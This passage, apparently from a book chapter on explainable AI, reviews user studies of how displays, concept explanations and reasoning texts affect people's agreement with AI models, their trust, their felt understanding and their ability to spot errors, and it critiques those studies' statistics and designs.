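Each model came with four displays, which made eight groups of 13 people. The table shows agreement with the recommended move. The last two rows leave out moves for which players used the sliders.

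| Display | Agreement with the accurate model (%) | Agreement with the less accurate model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 79.8 | 70.4 |
| Move and concepts | 84.5 | 73.9 |
| Move, concepts and sliders | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| Move, concepts, sliders and saliency maps | 76.0 | 78.5 |

The clinicians agreed with their model more often than it was right, but the players agreed with theirs less often than it was right. Across all displays, players followed about 80 per cent of the accurate model's recommendations. If that model was as accurate in the games as in the tests, players rejected good advice on at least 19 per cent of moves. Some may have preferred their own strategy.

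Ideally, people with the better model would agree with it much more often than people with the worse model agree with theirs. The difference was about 9 points when players saw only the recommended move and 11 when concepts were added. It fell to 4 points with sliders, and people who also had saliency maps agreed slightly more with the worse model. With 13 people per group, these differences may be due to chance, but they give no sign that a richer display helped players tell a good model from a bad one.

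Players who saw the concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the recommendation (91.0 against 84.6 per cent with the accurate model, and 81.4 against 78.1 per cent with the other model). Furby and colleagues report p-values of .042 for this gain and .036 for the rise in agreement. Both come from one-sided tests, which are set up in advance to detect only a positive effect. Two-sided tests would give about .08 and .07, above the usual .05 threshold.

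The sliders seem to have raised players' agreement with the model at Blackjack, but players used them on only about 60 moves in 1,456 games. They agreed with the model's initial recommendation on 46 of those moves and with its final one on 50. A player can also adjust the concepts until the model recommends the move they already wanted, which raises agreement without any change in trust. Slider use had no significant effect on players' accuracy.

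In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups and the choice of Blackjack, which isn't a typical task for these models. They also object to the sliders, because a fact such as whether the dealer's card is a ten is either true or false, so a value of 0.6 is hard to interpret. Their most serious objection is that no group played without help. Each player had one game without the model, but always the first, so practice could explain any later improvement. The clinicians' experiment also lacked a label-only group.

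### Feeling that one understands

People may accept a model's errors because a readable explanation makes them feel that they understand it. Psychologists call the general tendency to overestimate one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts work by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how bicycles and zips work until they had to explain them in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt that they understood an AI model after seeing its explanations, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

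*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding or performance. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) adds that an illusion of understanding can also lead people to dismiss good advice. It argues that people are especially likely to misread an explanation when they can't easily tell what it leaves out. A question list could have this weakness because readers can easily overlook a missing question.

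*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) shows how a verbal explanation can hide a defect. In their experiment, the researchers used systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, they removed the colour from the picture before giving it to the system. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly with colour and wrongly without it.

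The 160 participants saw every picture in colour and didn't know about the change. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they thought the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. The table gives the average ratings for the wrong answers.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
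|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour, which the systems couldn't see. One system said the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", and had apparently guessed the colour from the context. The higher ratings for shapes and materials may be partly justified, since an explanation can show that a system recognised a cube even though its answer was wrong. All the averages stayed in the lower half of the scale, so the explanations made poor systems look a little better but didn't persuade people that they were good.

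The systems were small by current standards, and a newer one might indicate that the picture had no colour. Still, a question list carries a similar risk, because an answerer produces the same display whether it guesses "yes" from the topic of a text or finds the evidence.

People's ratings of their own understanding can also differ from what they know. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured both in 61 people with no formal background in AI. One group used PatchLens, a program that shows which words a language model's internal states most resemble at each stage of processing. Users can also copy a state from one prompt to another to see whether the output changes. The other group used Transformer Explainer, a popular visual guide to how language models are built.

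Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about language models and rated from 1 to 5 how well they could explain nine related points. PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher (3.45 against 3.30) but got fewer questions right (57 against 67 per cent).

This looks like the illusion of explanatory depth, but both differences could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in ratings runs from −0.33 to 0.65, and the one for knowledge from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher also tended to know more, with rank correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Participants rated themselves right after the test, which may have made their ratings more realistic. The test covered language models in general, so it doesn't show whether either group could predict a particular model's output.

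PatchLens users rated their task as less mentally demanding than users of the other program did, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. The difference was statistically significant, but their test scores were no better, so how easy the two programs felt was a poor guide to what people knew afterwards.

Seeing more of a model can also reduce people's confidence. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 philosophy students examined a language model's internal states. Some students became more confident that they could explain how such a model produces text, and others became less confident. Those who lost confidence had been the most confident beforehand. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction because these students were making competent observations, but the workshop did not test their knowledge, so this interpretation is unconfirmed.

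People's ratings of an explanation may not depend on whether they saw one. In the Blackjack experiment, participants rated in a questionnaire how well the system explained itself, on a scale up to 1. Those who had seen only the accurate model's recommended moves gave it an average of 0.74, as high as some of the groups that had concepts and sliders. This fits with Hase and Bansal's study, which did not establish that better-rated explanations help people predict a model.

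### What happens when readers find a mistake

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured error detection, agreement and trust separately. Each of 800 people recruited online saw one picture with a short scenario, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put a mistake in the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

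Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning text | Said there was an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake added | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
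| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Contradictions and inventions were fairly easy to spot, and they lowered both agreement and trust. Most people overlooked missing steps, which had much less effect on either. Among people who saw a flawed text, those who noticed the mistake rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, almost the same as people who saw an intact text.

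Finding a mistake may make people trust a system less, but disagreement may also lead people to find mistakes, because those who disagree with a moral verdict have more reason to look for faults in the argument. The close correlation between agreement and trust (0.82) also fits this explanation. The comparison between types of text is better evidence that mistakes reduce trust, because the researchers decided which texts contained mistakes. But they asked about errors before trust, which may have strengthened the effect.

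When the text used confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5 per cent of people reported an error, compared with 50.4 per cent when it used words such as "might". These rates seem to include the intact texts, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Agreement and trust hardly changed. A bare "yes" on a question list resembles the confident wording, because it doesn't show how sure the answerer was.

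The experiment had no group that saw the verdict without the reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning raised or lowered trust overall. It also provides little evidence about appropriate reliance, because the main results combine verdicts that matched the reference label with verdicts that didn't, and people can reasonably disagree with a label on a moral question.

### Whether readable features raise or lower trust

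None of the experiments on felt understanding or reasoning texts used question-labelled features. Sieker and colleagues found that explanations improved people's opinion of systems that had just given a wrong answer, which suggests that readability inflates trust. Park and colleagues' results suggest that exposing mistakes lowers trust. These can both be true if people somewhat trust a readable explanation until they find a mistake in it.

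For a question list, trust would then depend on whether readers find wrong answers, rather than on whether the prediction is wrong. Trust would fall for the fake invoice, where readers should follow the classifier despite a wrong answer, but not for the accountant's request, where they should overrule it even though every answer is right.

So designers shouldn't count either more trust or less trust as a success. Discrimination is a better measure, and the email and sparrow results are detailed enough to calculate it. In the email experiment, discrimination was about 43 points with the label alone and 55 with fixed concepts. Both groups followed nearly the same share of the model's correct predictions (88 and 87 per cent), but people who saw concepts followed fewer of the wrong ones.

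With the sparrows, discrimination was about 40 points in both groups, because people who saw fixed concepts seem to have accepted more of both correct and wrong predictions. The contrast between the studies is tentative, since each had so few wrong predictions. But stated trust and confidence did not differ noticeably between these displays, so the contrast would not have shown up in questionnaires alone.
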